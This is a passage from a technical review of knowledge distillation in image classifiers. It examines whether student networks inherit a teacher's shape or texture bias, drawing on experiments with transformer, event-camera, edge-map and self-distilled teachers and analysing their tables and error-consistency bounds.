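This fits the architectural explanation, but Swin-Tiny is a poor substitute for the ViT-B/32 used in the shape-bias experiment because it has little shape preference to pass on. Morrison and colleagues measured its shape bias at 25.2%, slightly below their figure for ResNet-50. The CKA comparison therefore shows that a ResNet can match a transformer's outputs without adopting its inner representation, but not that this is why ViT-B/32's shape preference failed to transfer.

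*Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) also suggests that the student's architecture matters more than the teacher's. It compares attribution scores, which describe the parts of a picture that a classifier's answer depends on. For ResNet-34 students, these scores barely differed whether the teacher was a deep ResNet, another convolutional network or a vision transformer. But since they barely differed even between the two convolutional teachers, the scores may be insensitive to the choice of teacher.

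### Other explanations

The heavily weighted student of the stylized teacher reached 0.50, so a small ResNet can prefer shape. If architecture is the obstacle, it must hinder the transfer itself. Three other differences between the two experiments could also have hindered the transfer.

ViT-B/32 has a weaker shape bias than the stylized teacher, 0.615 against 0.81, but this explains little of why its student scored so low. Logit matching closed 8% of the gap between student and stylized teacher when the teacher had a low weight, and 48% when it had a high weight. Closing the same shares of the smaller gap to ViT-B/32 would have given its student a shape bias of about 0.24 or 0.40, respectively. The student scored 0.20. The difference from 0.24 is close to the smallest the test can detect, but the difference from 0.40 is well above that.

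Another is the teacher's weight in the loss, which the published settings give as 0.2, with 1.0 for the true labels. Weight certainly matters for other teachers. In *The Shape of Events*, an event-camera teacher raised a ResNet-34's shape bias from 0.212 to 0.375, and to 0.487 when the student learned from soft labels alone. Yet weight alone does not explain the contrast between the stylized teacher and the transformer. The weights listed for the stylized teacher look reversed, and there are two ways to read the list:

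- If only the stylized entries are reversed, the lightly weighted stylized teacher had about a ninth of the labels' weight and raised shape bias by 0.05. The transformer had a fifth of the labels' weight and raised it by nothing.
- If the whole list is reversed, the transformer had five times the labels' weight, and the student should have moved a long way.

The first reading takes the transformer's settings as printed. On that reading, nobody has yet tested heavy distillation from ViT-B/32, which might still have shifted the student.

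The remaining difference is where the teacher's preference comes from and how visible it is in ordinary photographs. The stylized teacher's mistakes on these photographs may have led its student to rely less on texture. ViT-B/32 makes only about as many mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50, so its answers may do much less to reduce a student's reliance on texture.

Part of the teacher's preference for shape may come from its large patches. In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that transformers with larger patches perform better when texture is altered but worse under other changes to the image. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* reports a shape bias of 0.455 for a ViT of the teacher's size with 16-pixel patches, though in a separate evaluation. A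 ResNet that receives only the teacher's final probabilities gets no direct information about patch size.

### An experiment to separate them

The shape-biased teachers needed for a decisive test already exist. In the cue-decomposition work, a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/16 trained on stylized images reached shape biases of 0.825 and 0.938. One could distil each of these, and an ordinary ViT-B/16, into ResNet-18 students on ordinary photographs, using several teacher weights. The table shows how much of the gap a student would close under each explanation with a heavy teacher weight.

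| Main obstacle | Stylized ResNet-101 | Stylized ViT | Ordinary ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in architecture | Much | Little | Little |
| Low teacher weight | Much | Much | Much |
| Preference barely visible in answers to photographs | Much | Much | Little |

The stylized ViT is the important addition because it combines the architecture that failed with the training data that worked. Repeating the experiment with only the photographs that all three teachers classify correctly would show how much the results depend on copied mistakes. No one appears to have run this experiment.

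### Passing on an architecture's assumptions

Distillation between very different architectures can transfer some built-in preferences. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) paired a small convolutional network with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of the first layer connects to every pixel. A convolutional network recognises a digit that has moved because it applies the same filters everywhere, while an MLP has to learn each position separately.

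All the networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits. The distilled students learned from soft labels alone, at a temperature of 5. The tests included resized or moved digits, which no network had seen in training. Each figure is the average of four runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary digits | Resized | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, independent | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| MLP, independent | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
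| MLP taught by an MLP | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP taught by a convolutional network | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Convolutional network taught by an MLP | 99.0 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

The convolutional teacher closed 65% of the gap on resized digits and 23% on moved ones, compared with 27% and 4% for the MLP teacher, so soft labels in general account for only part of the gain. The student also became more like the convolutional teacher in its last hidden layer, and their errors overlapped more. Abnar and colleagues show this overlap in diagrams without correcting for accuracy, and the student's higher accuracy alone could have changed the overlap.

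They also tested how tightly a teacher constrains its students. They trained pairs of MLPs from the same initial weights but with the training images in different orders, then averaged the weights of each pair in varying proportions. The averaged networks performed badly when the two MLPs were independent, which suggests that training had reached two unrelated solutions. When both MLPs were students of the same teacher, the averaged networks performed almost as well as the students.

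In the reverse direction, a convolutional network taught by an MLP lost less than one point on resized and moved digits, and its last hidden layer did not become more like the MLP's. Similarly, the convolutional student in the ViT experiment kept its own preference. The resemblance is limited because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which guarantees much of its tolerance to movement, but nothing in its design guarantees a preference for texture.

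The same work's language experiment is less one-sided. The task was to predict whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. An LSTM, which reads one word at a time, was 97.7% accurate, and a transformer was 95.4% accurate. Learning from the LSTM raised the transformer to 96.0%, closing 24% of the gap between them. Learning from the transformer lowered the LSTM to 96.8%, a drop equal to 38% of the gap, while learning from a second LSTM barely lowered its accuracy. A network with strong built-in assumptions can therefore still take on some of the weaknesses of a teacher that lacks those assumptions.

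These results weaken the argument that a difference in architecture is enough to block inheritance. But they come from small networks and simple tasks, with students that trained without true labels and so relied on the teacher much more than the published settings for ViT-B/32 imply.

### Does a convolutional teacher make a transformer prefer texture?

If a flexible student takes on its teacher's assumptions, a transformer taught by an ordinary convolutional network should rely more on texture. The released DeiT models allow a rough test of this. The earlier comparison with the stylized teacher used Morrison and colleagues' scores for the two smaller models, and the table adds the largest.

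| Model | Accuracy, plain → distilled (%) | Shape bias, plain → distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 71.9 → 74.4 | 29.4 → 31.1 |
| DeiT-Small | 79.7 → 81.1 | 38.3 → 36.7 |
| DeiT-Base | 81.8 → 83.2 | 42.3 → 39.6 |

Shape bias fell in the two larger models and rose in the smallest, for an average fall of 0.9 points. Even if all 1,280 test images had produced a usable answer, the margin of error on each score would be nearly three points either way. The table is consistent with a small shift towards texture or no shift at all, but a large shift is unlikely.

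DeiT is also a weak test of whether students inherit a teacher's cue preference. Its released students learned from the teacher's top answer instead of its soft labels, and a top answer conveys little about which cue produced it. Morrison and colleagues did not test the teacher, so the size of the gap between teacher and student is unknown. Naseer and colleagues used a shape token to show that a convolutional teacher can pass some cue preference to a transformer, but their teacher had an unusually strong preference.

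More recent work on convolutional teachers for transformers mostly measures accuracy. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, studied transformers that train on small datasets, where they usually do badly. They argue that what a convolutional network has to offer lies in the arrangement of its features. If the input shifts by $\delta$, the feature map $f$ shifts with it,

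$$f(\tau_\delta x) = \tau_\delta f(x)$$

where $\tau_\delta$ stands for the shift. A method that averages the features over all positions, or compares only logits, discards the positions that this property refers to. A convolutional student can restore the property through its own filters, but a transformer cannot.

Their method keeps the teacher's grid throughout. On CIFAR-100 it raised a DeiT-Tiny's accuracy from 65.1% to 82.4%, well above its teacher's 70.4%. The gain disappeared when they shuffled only the positions in the teacher's grid. This is good evidence that the accuracy gain depends on position, but weaker evidence that logits transfer nothing, since Abnar and colleagues' MLP learned some tolerance to movement from logits alone.

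It is also unclear whether such a student would rely more on shape or texture. The teacher's input images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which preserves little fine texture, while the student's are 224 by 224. A convolutional teacher of this kind might therefore push a transformer towards shape.

### Why feature matching often fails for transformers

Distillation often lowers a transformer's accuracy when the student is trained to match the teacher's internal features, a method meant to pass on more than the final answers. Tian, Xu and Li (2025) tested this in *Distillation Dynamics* with a 24-layer transformer, CaiT-S24, as the teacher and DeiT-Tiny as the student. They trained every student to match the teacher's logits, and some to match its features as well, either through a small trained projector or by comparing the spatial frequencies of the feature maps.

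| What the student matched | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Logits only | 76.99 |
| Logits and first layer, by frequency | 77.00 |
| Logits and last layer, by frequency | 76.83 |
| Logits and last layer, by projector | 76.72 |
| Logits, first and last layers, by frequency | 77.08 |
| Logits only, longer training | 78.07 |
| Logits and last layer, by frequency, longer training | 77.59 |

The proposed explanation is that the teacher spreads information over more channels than the student has. Channels are the separate numbers that describe each patch. In the teacher's early layers, the activations become more concentrated as the network discards detail. In the later layers they spread out again, and the teacher uses all its channels together to represent the classes. The teacher, CaiT-S24, has 384 channels and the student, DeiT-Tiny, has 192, so the student cannot reproduce this arrangement,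 and trying to do so pulls it away from a more compact solution that would suit it. The last layers of a ResNet-101 stay compact, which would explain why small convolutional students can match a convolutional teacher's features.

Some of the supporting measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Tian and colleagues infer the spread from a frequency analysis along the list of channels, but the order of that list is arbitrary, and reordering it would change the frequencies without changing what the network computes. They also find that entropy, which is high when activations take many different values, falls and then rises through the network, as the average size of the activations does. The entropy and size curves are not independent evidence, because they sort the activations of all layers into the same 100 bins, and a layer with small activations fills few bins and so tends to have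 low entropy.

The accuracies do not depend on these measurements, but most of the differences are a few tenths of a point and have no margins of error. Halving the weight on the last layer's features lowered accuracy further, from 76.83% to 76.48%. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the features point the student in the wrong direction, though the drop could also be noise. But adding the last layer's features also lowered accuracy with a ViT-Large teacher, from 76.85% to 76.58%.

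The channel explanation fits ResNet-18 less well. The Hint student of ViT-B/32 matched the last layer of a wider transformer, yet it ended half a point more accurate than the independent student. It also still preferred texture. On ordinary photographs, a student may be able to use fur and other surface patterns to predict much of what the transformer's last layer represents.

### Small students of large pretrained transformers

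Many current students learn from much larger transformers trained on hundreds of millions of images. There appear to be no cue-conflict scores from 2025 or 2026 that compare such students with the same networks trained without a teacher. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested DINOv2, a family of transformers whose smaller members are students of the largest. They found that the small ViT-S/14 significantly preferred shape both on cue-conflict images and on their own test. But they report significance levels for these models instead of scores, and they didn't test an undistilled ViT-S/14, so the preference could come from the training images rather than the teacher.

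Studies that distilled these teachers into convolutional students had other aims. *X-Distill* (2026) distilled DINOv2 teachers into a ResNet-18 for controlling robots, and found no significant difference between using a teacher with 21 million parameters and one with 304 million. The ResNet-18 did much better than a transformer student of the same size. Its success could come from the teacher's features, convolution's advantage when data are scarce, or both, and results on robot tasks do not show whether it relies more on shape than texture.

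A shared architecture does not ensure that a student closely resembles its teacher either. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) compared DINOv3 students with their teacher, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,670 galaxies. It measured the share of each galaxy's nearest neighbours, by feature similarity, that two models have in common. On images from a ground-based survey, the smallest student shared 25.0% with its teacher and 24.3% with a group of unrelated models. A student four times as large shared 26.0% and 23.1%. Galaxy images are very different from the photographs these models usually process, but the result suggests that a student's small size, as well as its architecture, can make it differ from a transformer teacher.

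## Teachers that see edges, events or shape maps instead of photographs

The stylized and transformer teachers classified ordinary photographs, so they could pass on a preference for shape only to the extent that they had learned to ignore texture. Another approach removes much of the texture from the teacher's input. The teacher gets an edge drawing of each picture, or a recording from a special camera, while the student gets the ordinary photograph and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

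In the two-cue example, a teacher whose input has no texture must have a weight of 0 on texture. Its student still trains on photographs in which fur and outline usually indicate the same class, so the student can predict most of the teacher's answers from the fur.

### What an event camera records

*The Shape of Events*, by Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (September 2026), is the fullest test of this design. Its teacher learned from an event camera. In such a camera, as the survey *Event-based Vision* (2019) explains, every pixel works independently and produces a signal, called an event, only when its brightness changes by a set amount. With $L$ for the logarithm of the brightness and $C$ for the threshold, a pixel produces an event when

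$$|L(t)-L(t-\Delta t)| > C$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since its last event. If the image moves across the sensor with velocity $v$, the change in $L$ is roughly $-\nabla L\cdot v\,\Delta t$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points across an edge and is larger for a stronger edge, so strong edges produce many events and plain surfaces produce none. An edge parallel to the motion also produces none, and *Event-based Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2023) notes that it becomes invisible in the recording.

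*N-ImageNet* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2021) recorded the ImageNet photographs from a monitor with an event camera. Because the photographs were still, motors moved the camera around a small square so that edges in every direction would produce events. Each photograph was thus paired with a recording, which was turned into an image with two channels, one for pixels that became brighter and one for pixels that became darker. A pixel's value depends on how recent its latest event is compared with those of other pixels, with a penalty for isolated events, which are probably noise. A ResNet-34 trained on these images classified 48.43% of the validation recordings correctly. A simpler version, which recorded only whether each pixel had produced an event, reached 46.36%, so the network's accuracy depends mostly on where brightness changed rather than when.

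The recordings contain no colour, but they do contain texture, because fur also has edges and the constantly moving camera turns them into events. Kihara and colleagues acknowledge this and expect only that contours survive more reliably than texture. They also found that power falls with spatial frequency $f$ as $1/f^{2.46}$ in the photographs and $1/f^{1.48}$ in the event images, so the event images have relatively more fine detail. They do not report the teacher's own shape bias, which would show whether it relies on outlines or fur. One could measure it by displaying the cue-conflict images on the same monitor.

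### How the student responds to the teacher

The student in the main experiment is also a ResNet-34. With $\alpha$ for the teacher's weight, its loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}}(x_{\text{strong}})+\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_t(x_{\text{event}})\,\|\,p_s(x_{\text{weak}})\bigr)$$

The student processes two versions of each photograph. It is trained on the true label using $x_{\text{strong}}$, a random crop that may cover as little as 8% of the picture and is further distorted at random. It is compared with the teacher using $x_{\text{weak}}$, a plain central crop. The temperature is 3.

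Kihara and colleagues trained students with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 and to 1, and a value of 1 leaves out the true labels. The table also includes their controls, which are all ResNet-34s. The control students that had a teacher used an $\alpha$ of 0.2.

| How the network trained | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 0.212 | 73.9 | 23.7 |
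| Event teacher, weight 0.2 | 0.375 | 69.7 | 28.1 |
| Event teacher, weight 1 | 0.487 | 53.5 | 24.5 |
| Photograph teacher | 0.214 | 74.7 | 24.4 |
| Greyscale teacher | 0.251 | 74.6 | 25.6 |
| Black-and-white teacher | 0.284 | 64.8 | 23.5 |
| Edge-map teacher | 0.270 | 71.1 | 27.9 |
| No teacher, random noise added to photographs | 0.258 | 74.4 | 25.4 |
| No teacher, stylized and ordinary images | 0.428 | 72.2 | 30.8 |
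| No teacher, adversarial training | 0.572 | 66.0 | 21.3 |

The event teacher raised its students' shape bias by 0.163 at the lower weight and 0.275 at the higher one. Each score comes from a single training run, but the choice of test images could explain only a few hundredths of either gain. Shape bias cannot exceed 1, so if the teacher's is higher than the independent student's, the two students closed at least 21% and 35% of the gap to the teacher.

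The two gains in shape bias probably have different causes. At weight 0.2, the student was worse than the independent student on photographs but better on sketches, on photographs reduced to pure black and white (49.0% against 41.4%) and on silhouettes (5.4% against 3.3%). It evidently recognises more shapes, which the shape-bias ratio alone could not show. At weight 1, accuracy on sketches fell back almost to the independent student's level, and accuracy on black-and-white pictures fell well below it, to 34.9%. The further rise in shape bias is therefore probably due more to lost sensitivity to texture than to any improvement in recognising shapes. The student at weight 1 also lost more than twice as much accuracy as the student of Ojha and colleagues' heavily weighted stylized teacher, which reached a similar shape bias.

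Kihara and colleagues describe their result as a shift in preference rather than reduced reliance on texture, because of Burgert and colleagues' objection to cue-conflict tests.

### Other teachers, and no teacher at all

The student of a teacher that saw ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 0.214, almost the same as the independent student, so soft labels at this weight do not raise shape bias by themselves. Removing colour from the teacher's input explains only part of the effect, since the greyscale and black-and-white teachers raised their students' shape bias by 0.039 and 0.072. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the students of the photograph, greyscale and black-and-white teachers trained with a lower learning rate than the event students.

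The edge-map teacher is a closer match. Its input came from the Canny algorithm, which draws white lines where brightness changes sharply and leaves the rest black. Its student was trained with the same settings as the event student and did equally well on sketches, but its shape bias rose by only 0.058, about a third of the event student's gain.

A test with very fine-grained noise suggests a reason. The noise lowered accuracy by 35.5 points for the edge-map student, 29.6 for the independent student and 12.2 for the event student. The edge-map student may have learned to rely on fine edges. Fur has many of these, so it could mislead the student on cue-conflict images, which contain much more fur than sketches do.

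Kihara and colleagues also imitated an event camera by making two slightly shifted and recoloured copies of each photograph and giving the teacher the difference in brightness between them. This teacher's student withstood fine noise even better than the event student, losing 10.7 points. But it recognised only 20.5% of the sketches, fewer than the independent student, so tolerance of fine noise does not ensure better recognition of shapes. They do not report this student's shape bias.

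Two networks reached a high shape bias without any teacher. One trained on both stylized and ordinary images and scored 0.428, although its training on style-transferred images may have helped it on the cue-conflict images. It lost less accuracy on photographs than the event student and did best on sketches. The other used adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training image slightly to make the network misclassify it. It had the highest shape bias, 0.572, but was worse than the independent student on sketches and on black-and-white pictures. The shape-bias ratio can therefore rise this far without any improvement in recognising shapes.

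A high shape bias therefore does not require an event teacher, and Kihara and colleagues do not say that it does. They report that, of the six alternatives they compared, only the event teacher, at weight 0.2, improved all four of tolerance of colour changes, accuracy on sketches, resistance to fine noise and average performance on 19 other image datasets.

When Kihara and colleagues shuffled pieces of the picture, the event student's accuracy fell more steeply than the independent student's as the pieces became smaller. The network trained on stylized and ordinary images behaved much like the independent student. They conclude that the event student depends on large-scale shape. It may also be more sensitive to the artificial edges where the pieces meet, since its accuracy fell when heavy pixelation broke up real edges.

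### Other architectures and a stronger recipe

Kihara and colleagues repeated the distillation with four other convolutional designs, each time using an event teacher of the same design as the student. The table gives the accuracies.

| Design | Teacher on recordings (%) | Independent student on photographs (%) | Student, weight 0.2 (%) | Student, weight 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 48.4 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 53.5 |
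| VGG-16 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.1 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 59.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 52.4 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 51.6 | 83.5 | 76.6 | 67.4 |

On cue-conflict images, the VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base students moved clearly towards shape at both weights. The results are scatter plots with one point per category and no overall scores, so the size of the shift cannot be compared with ResNet-34's. For ResNet-50 and RepLKNet, the evidence about shape comes from tests that shuffle and rotate pieces of the picture. All the event students lost accuracy faster than their independent counterparts as the pieces became smaller.

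Kihara and colleagues think that the effect of event distillation weakens in larger networks. Their main evidence comes from test images with small adversarial changes. The students at weight 0.2 were more robust to these changes than the independent students in 19 of 30 comparisons, and 10 of the 11 exceptions came from ConvNeXt-Base and RepLKNet. This is only indirect evidence about shape bias. These two networks are larger but also more modern in design, so their size may not be the cause.

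Better training also reduces the event teacher's benefit. Kihara and colleagues retrained the ResNet-34 students for 300 passes with heavier augmentation. The advantage on sketches shrank from 4.4 points to 2.0, mainly because the independent student improved from 23.7% to 27.0%, and the advantage under changes of hue halved from 3.6 points to 1.8. They don't report cue-conflict scores for the retrained networks, so the cue-conflict gain of 0.163 may also be smaller with current training methods.

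### Inaccurate teachers, diffuse labels and different crops

Low accuracy alone does not explain the event student's shape bias of 0.375. The student of the black-and-white teacher lost twice as much accuracy as the event student at weight 0.2, but its shape bias reached only 0.284. Low accuracy might still contribute. The event teacher misclassifies more than half of the validation recordings, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that when they varied how a ResNet-50 was trained, shape bias generally rose as accuracy on photographs fell.

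The 48% figure probably also understates the quality of the labels. During distillation, the teacher labels the same recordings of training photographs that it learned from. Its accuracy on them is almost certainly higher than on the validation set, though Kihara and colleagues do not report it. Better labels would help explain how a ConvNeXt-Base trained only on its teacher's soft labels reached 71.0% when the teacher scored 52.4%.

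A related worry is that an unsure teacher spreads its probability over many classes, and that such diffuse labels weaken the student's reliance on texture whatever the teacher's input. Kihara and colleagues offer three replies:

- The greyscale and black-and-white teachers also receive less information than a photograph teacher, so they should be less confident too. This is plausible, but Kihara and colleagues did not measure any teacher's confidence.
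- Diffuse labels are not known to produce such a consistent set of changes, from smoother filters in the first layer to better accuracy on sketches. This has some force, but few people have looked for such effects.
- If diffuse labels merely diluted the teaching, the student trained on them alone should show the weakest effects, whereas it has the higher shape bias. This reply fails, because if diffuse labels themselves raise shape bias, a student trained only on them should indeed score highest.

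The edge-map teacher provides better evidence. It classified 55.8% of its own validation images correctly, only seven percentage points more than the event teacher, yet it raised shape bias about a third as much. Kihara and colleagues did not run a decisive test, which would soften a photograph teacher's labels until they were as diffuse as the event teacher's.

The crops are a more serious problem. During distillation, the teacher's recording may be flipped left to right or shifted by up to 20 pixels, independently of the student's central crop. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, found that students were most accurate when they saw the same view as the teacher, and otherwise levelled off at lower accuracy. Kihara and colleagues reply that a flipped butterfly is still a butterfly, so the class probabilities remain valid, and that random label noise would not produce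 such coherent effects. Both points are reasonable. The mismatch may well have lowered accuracy, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour shape. Kihara and colleagues concede that they did not isolate its effect.

The size of the crop, however, can affect shape bias directly. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s without a teacher and found a shape bias of 0.195 with random crops and 0.284 with central crops. A small random crop often cuts off much of an object's outline but leaves its texture. With central crops, the network named the shape on 16.3% of the cue-conflict images, up from 11.7% with random crops, and the texture on 41.1%, down from 48.4%.

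This matters most for the student trained at weight 1, which received only central crops, whereas the independent student received random crops. If ResNet-34 responds to central crops as ResNet-50 did, the crops could account for about a third of the student's gain of 0.275. At weight 0.2 the crops account for much less, because the student of the photograph teacher also received central crops for distillation, and that student's shape bias did not rise.

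Cropping may also have influenced the teachers. The event teacher trained on whole pictures that were at most flipped or shifted, while the black-and-white teacher, and apparently the edge-map teacher, trained on random crops. The event teacher's shape bias may therefore come partly from training only on whole objects, and an edge-map teacher trained the same way might have closed some of the gap between 0.270 and 0.375.

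Kihara and colleagues discuss augmentation only as a possible explanation for the smooth first-layer filters of the student trained at weight 1. They argue that mild augmentation leaves out distortions without pushing filters towards smoothness, and they cite Hermann and colleagues to support their view that augmentation is not the main influence. But Hermann and colleagues found that augmentation affected texture bias much more than architecture or the training objective did.

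There is therefore good evidence that an event teacher makes its student prefer shape at weight 0.2, where the photograph teacher's student is a suitable control. It is less clear that the events themselves cause this. The event camera also recorded flat pictures on a monitor, so the experiment does not show what a teacher trained on event recordings of real objects would pass on.

### Photograph and shape networks that train together

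Pairing photographs with low-texture pictures can raise a network's shape bias even without a trained teacher. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 to give a photograph and a sketch of it similar features. The network's shape bias was 46%, compared with 29% for a ResNet-18 trained similarly on photographs alone and 20% for an ordinary classifier.

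Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, combined this kind of matching with classification. Two ResNet-18s train side by side, one on photographs and the other, called ShapeNet, on edge maps of the same photographs. The edge maps come from the Sobel filter, which estimates how fast brightness changes horizontally ($I_x$) and vertically ($I_y$) at each pixel and combines the two as $\sqrt{I_x^2+I_y^2}$. The result is softer than a Canny map because weak edges remain as faint lines. With $z$ and $p$ for the photograph network's features and probabilities, and $z'$ and $p'$ for ShapeNet's, the photograph network's loss is

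$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \gamma\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2$$

ShapeNet has the corresponding loss with the roles reversed, so it also changes during training. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, ShapeNet classified 52.7% of the edge maps correctly, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on edge maps alone. Neither network is a fixed teacher, so the fraction of the gap closed does not have its usual meaning here. Only the photograph network is used after training, and it needs no edge maps.

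The main control pairs two networks that both see photographs in the same way. The table gives averages over three runs. The stylized images are TinyImageNet pictures redrawn in other styles at half or full strength. In the last test, the training photographs had a different colour tint for each of ten classes, and the test photographs were untinted.

| Accuracy (%) | TinyImageNet | Half stylized | Fully stylized | Tint removed |
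|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network alone | 62.2 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 14.7 |
| Paired with another photograph network | 64.1 | not reported | not reported | 13.7 |
| Paired with ShapeNet | 65.7 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 57.3 |

On ordinary TinyImageNet images, more than half of the gain came from having a partner of any kind. The improvement on stylized images was modest. At half stylization strength, the network paired with ShapeNet kept 35% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 33% for the network trained alone. At full strength, the figures were 11% and 9%. Gowda and colleagues interpret this as lower texture bias, but they report no cue-conflict scores. Without stylized-image results for the paired photograph networks, it is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to shape.

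The effect on tinted images is much larger and clearly comes from the edge maps, because a second photograph network did not help at all. A network trained and tested on edge maps alone reached 77.8%, and the photograph network closed about two thirds of the gap to it. The contrast with the stylized images makes sense if the network learns to ignore mainly what its partner's input lacks, since an edge map removes a tint almost completely but keeps much of the pattern of fur.

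Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *LSFSL*, applied the same idea to few-shot learning, where a network must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. They first trained a photograph network and a Sobel network together on a set of classes, with the same two kinds of matching in both directions. They then froze the photograph network and fitted a simple classifier to its features for each new task. In the standard test, each task is to choose among five new classes.

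With one example per class from miniImageNet, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.7%, and with five examples it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Matching only the outputs (63.9%) or only the features (63.4%) gave part of the one-example gain. When the labelled examples of the new classes had misleading tints, accuracy with five examples rose much more, from 68.8% to 79.2%. When only the familiar classes had misleading tints, accuracy barely changed (66.0% and 66.3%), although this case is closer to the tint test in which ShapeNet had helped a lot.

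The evidence about texture is weaker than in the earlier work. Padmanabhan and colleagues show that the new network does better than the old one at every strength of stylization, but they report this only as a curve and include no pair of photograph networks as a control. No later study appears to have measured shape bias on cue-conflict images for either method.

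## Whether students repeat their teacher's mistakes on ordinary images

Testing a student on ordinary photographs can show whether it misclassifies the same ones as its teacher, but it gives little evidence of whether the student relies on shape or texture. The studies of shared errors are larger than the shape-bias experiments, but few distinguish between mistakes a student copied and mistakes that any two networks would share.

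### DeiT and its convolutional teacher

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) introduced the DeiT models in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They counted how often the largest one labelled an ImageNet photograph differently from its teacher, RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network of about the same size. The distilled DeiT learned from the true labels through its class token and from the teacher's top prediction through its distillation token.

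| | Wrong (%) | Label differs from teacher's (%) | Label differs from undistilled DeiT's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional teacher | 17.1 | | 13.3 |
| Undistilled DeiT | 18.2 | 13.3 | |
| Distilled DeiT, class token | 17.0 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Distilled DeiT, distillation token | 16.9 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Distilled DeiT, both tokens | 16.6 | 10.2 | 10.7 |

Distillation reduced DeiT's disagreement with its convolutional teacher from 13.3% to 10.2%, a relative drop of 23%. The distilled DeiT agrees slightly more often with the teacher than with a DeiT trained without distillation. A three-point change across 50,000 validation photographs is far too large to be sampling noise, but the table does not show how much the figures vary between training runs.

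Two networks that give different labels may still both be wrong, so disagreement does not directly measure shared errors. Error consistency (κ), the overlap in errors beyond chance, depends on the fraction $m$ of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{m}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the overlap expected by chance. Touvron and colleagues did not calculate κ, but their table sets limits on it. If exactly one network is right, the labels must differ, so $m$ cannot exceed the disagreement. The error rates give a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.720 for the distilled DeiT and its teacher, and 0.709 for the undistilled one. κ is therefore at least 1 − 0.102/0.280, or 0.64, with distillation and at least 1 − 0.133/0.291, or 0.54, without it.

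These lower bounds do not prove that κ rose. In principle, most of the disagreements could be images that both networks get wrong but label differently. κ could then be as high as 0.98 with distillation and 0.96 without it, so the two possible ranges overlap almost completely. A rise is still likely. If both networks are wrong in a quarter of the disagreements, κ is 0.73 with distillation and 0.66 without it. If that share is a quarter for the distilled DeiT, it would have to be above 40% for the undistilled one to eliminate the rise.

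Some of the extra agreement comes from better accuracy, because two networks agree whenever both are right. The distilled DeiT classified 1.6% more of the photographs correctly. If the teacher was right on all of those, they account for about half of the 3.1-point fall in disagreement. Distillation from any teacher might have caused part of the rest. Touvron and colleagues also distilled a DeiT from another DeiT, which could have tested this, but they do not report how often that student disagreed with the convolutional network.

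The same model's shape bias barely changed in the earlier comparison of the released networks. So a student can become noticeably more like its teacher on ordinary photographs while its preference for shape or texture changes little, although the teacher's preference may already have been close to the student's.

### Students that could match their teacher but do not

DeiT, whose architecture differs from its teacher's, still disagrees with it on a tenth of the photographs. Students with the same architecture as their teacher also fail to match it perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied this second case, called self-distillation, in which a perfect copy is possible because the student could have the same weights as the teacher. The loss left out the true labels, so the students were trained only to match the teacher.

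With a small network and handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of the test digits when given enough training images. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training set. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 distilled from another ResNet-50 agreed with its teacher on 85.5% of the test images. By the same calculation as for DeiT, its κ with the teacher was at least 0.61.

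The study's most useful control for testing inheritance is a student distilled in the same way from a different, independently trained teacher. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the teacher was an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of five ResNet-56s. Its own students agreed with it on up to 86% of test images, and students of the unrelated teacher often agreed with it nearly as much. Much of the agreement between a distilled student and its teacher therefore comes from general accuracy or from being distilled from any teacher.

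Stanton and colleagues then investigated why students fall short. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement with the teacher by only two or three points. More varied training images also helped a little, but made the teacher harder to match on the training images. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, a self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of the images it was training on.

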